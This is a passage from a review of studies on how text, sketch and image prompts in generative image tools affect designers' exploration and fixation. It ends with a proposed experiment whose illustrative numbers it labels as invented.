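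The prompts are weak evidence of wider thinking because Inkspire supplied many of the words. With plain ControlNet, one participant started with "serenity lamp" and then described the same lamp at greater length, adding clear glass and a black base. With Inkspire, the same person chose silk, a river and a waterfall from the suggestions for the chair. The number of strokes may matter more, because people using plain ControlNet often drew a single idea at length, and the effort may have made them reluctant to abandon it.

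The researchers wanted to reduce fixation but didn't measure it. Their outlines hide the colours and textures of a polished picture but keep its shape, and one participant said the overlay helped with drawing the next line. A designer could therefore still trace the form of a generated chair without copying its surface. The tool also reuses the same starting noise for each picture unless the user asks for a change, which favours consistency over variety.

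### Drawing compared with typing

Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of input type in *Reviving Reflection-in-Action*, their 2026 follow-up to the avatar experiment. Nine design students each designed mascots for three apps, one of them for hiking, in 20-minute sessions. They typed prompts in one session, only sketched in another, and sketched and added short tags in the third. Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated pictures from these inputs, and the students drew their own ideas on paper.

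Two experts sorted and rated the paper sketches without knowing which input the students had used. The researchers calculated variety and originality the same way as in the avatar experiment.

| | Text | Sketch | Sketch and tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas drawn on paper, all students | 55 | 68 | 54 |
| Probability of more ideas than with text | – | 74% | 45% |
| Probability of more variety than with text | – | 34% | 58% |
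| Probability of less originality than with text | – | 72% | 94% |

Sketching may have led to more ideas, but there is no sign that they were more varied. The clearest result is that originality was lower with tags, though only by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that a drawing and a description together constrained the model too much. They also mention that students may have drawn less carefully when they could rely on tags.

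The students preferred typing. There was a 99 percent probability that sketching alone lowered their enjoyment and their sense of being able to explore, although they drew the most ideas in that condition. Adding tags removed much of the frustration. Asking designers whether they felt they had explored is therefore a poor substitute for counting and comparing their ideas. This weakens the results for DesignPrompt and Inkspire.

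In both sketching conditions, the program added a hidden prompt asking for a rough coloured-pencil drawing of a mascot with new details. It did not add this to typed prompts. Any difference between the conditions could therefore come from the sketching, the rougher pictures or the request for new details.

Some students used the generator to check an idea they already had, and held on to that idea by redrawing their sketch until the picture matched it. Others got something unexpected, such as a snail that came back as a two-legged creature, part tortoise and part bird. The researchers neither gave the students an example to copy nor calculated a fixation score, so they can't say which kind of behaviour had more effect on the finished ideas.

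### Wider exploration without references

Several tools have widened people's exploration without asking them to supply a picture. In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) tested HAICo, a tool that separates finding ideas from refining a picture. The user types a task, such as a poster encouraging students to spend less time on their phones. HAICo shows a grid of ideas drawn from fields such as mythology, history and internet culture, and makes a full picture only after the user chooses one. When the user asks for a change, HAICo shows menus of ways to make it.

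Twenty-four people, mostly from computer science and none with formal design training, made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT.

| Average | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas turned into pictures | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Refinement prompts per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |
| Novelty of the posters, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Difference between one person's posters (CLIP distance) | 0.48 | 0.36 |

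The posters were about equally useful with both tools, according to five raters who didn't know which tool had produced which poster. (Four of the five had also been participants.)

Both tools used the same families of OpenAI models, and HAICo worked from written instructions, so its advantage came from the interface and the ideas it offered. Wen and colleagues tested the approach as a whole, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They found that GPT-5 produced more varied ideas when told to connect distant fields than when simply asked for creative and diverse ones. Some of the novelty therefore came from the language model, and two participants felt they were guiding and choosing its ideas more than having their own.

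Turning more ideas into pictures suggests that people were less attached to their first one, but Wen and colleagues didn't count features copied from an example. Their diversity score compares posters made by the same person. If HAICo gave everyone similar suggestions, each person's posters could become more varied while different people's posters became more alike.

In a more tightly controlled comparison by Choi and colleagues, twelve people with design backgrounds used the same canvas and image model, DALL-E 3, with two ways of making requests. In one, they typed prompts and could ask ChatGPT for help. In the other, they chose a property such as the character or drawing style, gave a direction such as "street musician", and moved a slider to set how unusual the suggestions should be.

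With the structured requests, participants generated 2.13 times as many pictures in the same 20 minutes, and the pictures were 12.5 percent more diverse as measured by CLIP. This is good evidence that structure alone can widen a search. But it covers only the pictures people looked at, so it doesn't show whether they fixated on one of them in their later work.

Tao and colleagues used pictures to help people write better prompts. Their tool picks out features of generated pictures, such as material and shape, and offers them as words for the next prompt. Fifty-two novices designed a chair with either this tool or an ordinary text interface. Those with the tool wrote longer prompts and got more diverse pictures, again measured with CLIP. Experts who didn't know which interface each person had used rated the tool users' designs as more novel. But the tool users were at times less satisfied,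 because their detailed prompts raised expectations that DALL-E 3 couldn't meet.

Menus, suggestions and vocabulary can therefore produce the kind of gain that a tool's designers might attribute to references. To show that references caused the gain, researchers would need to compare the same interface with and without them.

### Text tools and picture tools in a design course

Ge and Hou compared text-to-image and image-to-image tools more directly in their experiment on the Terracotta Warriors exhibition. They divided the 84 design students into four equal groups. Half the students used ChatGPT-4o to make images from text, and the other half used Midjourney to make images from other images. Within each half, one group received two photographs of the warriors, and the other received two abstract paintings of geometric blocks based on the photographs.

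All the students therefore saw references. Those with Midjourney gave pictures to the model, while those with ChatGPT had to put what they saw into words. The students had 30 minutes to think of ways to suggest a vast army with a single warrior and horse, and 25 minutes to draw one of them in more detail.

The table gives the judges' average scores for the first stage, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | ChatGPT, from text | Midjourney, from pictures | Abstract paintings | Photographs |
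|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 3.69 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 2.89 |
| Number of ideas | 3.92 | 2.74 | 3.61 | 3.05 |
| Variety of ideas | 3.85 | 2.70 | 3.62 | 2.94 |
| Practicality | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.85 | 3.34 |
| Repetition of generated pictures | 3.84 | 3.00 | 3.72 | 3.10 |

(The scores for number and variety are relative. The student with the most ideas got 7 and the one with the fewest got 1.)

Students working from text had more ideas than those working from pictures, and the judges found their ideas more original and more varied. This is the best evidence that giving a model pictures doesn't automatically widen exploration. Abstract references had a similar advantage over photographs. An abstract block can suggest many more things than a photograph of a statue, which mostly suggests that statue.

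The students working from text also repeated more of what the AI had drawn, perhaps because people borrow from pictures they find useful. If Midjourney's pictures were less useful to the students, the students had less reason to copy them.

In the second stage, students who had photographs and used ChatGPT scored well above those who had photographs and used Midjourney, both for originality (3.69 against 2.52) and detail (3.95 against 2.46). Among students with abstract paintings, the choice of tool made no significant difference on any of six measures. The low scores seem to have come from combining a realistic reference with a tool that works from pictures. Midjourney probably stayed close to the photographed statues, but Ge and Hou didn't measure how much the generated pictures resembled the references.

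Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the products, since ChatGPT can discuss a problem and suggest ideas in words, whereas Midjourney mainly returns pictures. A fairer test would give both groups the same model and let only one group supply pictures. The students also had only one day of training, which may not have been enough to learn to control Midjourney well.

The repetition score measures fixation on generated pictures, not on the references, so a student who copied a pose from a photograph could still score low. The paper's advice for the first stage reflects the trade-off. Its discussion recommends image-to-image tools with concrete references to limit fixation, while its conclusion recommends text-to-image tools with abstract references to increase creativity.

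### Picture prompts at a hackathon

At a design hackathon, 20 industrial design students used Midjourney to develop an emergency product for people at risk from forest fires. Midjourney accepts pictures as part of a prompt and has commands for changing all or part of a picture. The median student strongly agreed that the tool helped produce many ideas and a wide range of them. Students were divided on whether it had confined them to certain ideas, with a median of 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5.

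Records suggest that two students with opposite experiences of Midjourney also used picture prompts differently. One felt confined by the tool and wrote 179 prompts, none with pictures. Most were close variations on one another, and the student kept returning to handheld and key-ring devices. The other found Midjourney helpful throughout and wrote 161 prompts, including 19 with pictures, moving between various kinds of bags and jackets.

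The timing of the picture prompts suggests that they didn't cause the wider range. The second student tended to use them after large changes had given way to smaller ones, when an idea was already taking shape. New topics appeared when the student changed the wording. In this case, pictures seem to have helped the student develop an idea more than find one. These two students' work isn't evidence of how designers usually work, because researchers selected them for their contrasting answers. The hackathon also had no text-only group and no direct measure of fixation.

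### A test of defaults and fixation together

Nobody appears to have compared text-only prompts with text plus references while measuring both the model's training-data defaults and the designer's fixation. Researchers are building tools that could help with such a comparison. Baudoux, Guo and Goucher-Lambert (2025) built a system for creativity research that generates pictures from text and sketches. *ReVision* (2026) presents a tool that breaks a reference into elements the designer can recombine and vary. Its developers plan to test whether this moves novices from copying the surface of a reference to developing its ideas. That test would directly address fixation on references, but they would still need to measure the model's defaults.

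The chef poster could serve as a test. Researchers would first generate a few hundred images of chefs from plain prompts to establish the model's defaults, such as a man in a steel kitchen. They would then randomly assign designers to three groups. The first would type prompts without seeing a reference. The second would see a photograph of a woman cooking at a street stall but could only type prompts. The third would see the same photograph and supply it to the model. Comparing the second group with the other two would separate the photograph's effect on the designer from its effect on the model.

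In the finished posters, the researchers would count the model's defaults separately from incidental features of the photograph, such as a striped awning. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Group | Posters with the model's defaults | Posters with incidental features of the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70% | 5% |
| Photograph seen but not supplied | 55% | 25% |
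| Photograph seen and supplied | 20% | 65% |

Here the photograph would have weakened the model's defaults and given the designers something else to copy. A single variety score could fail to show this change, because a set of similar street stalls may be no more varied than a set of similar steel kitchens.

The result would also depend on who chooses the photograph. Posters may become more alike if all the designers receive the same one. If they each bring their own, the posters may differ widely even though every designer stays close to one picture. Researchers would therefore have to compare ideas both within each person's work and across the group. *FocusGen* cites research in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made ideas less diverse across users.
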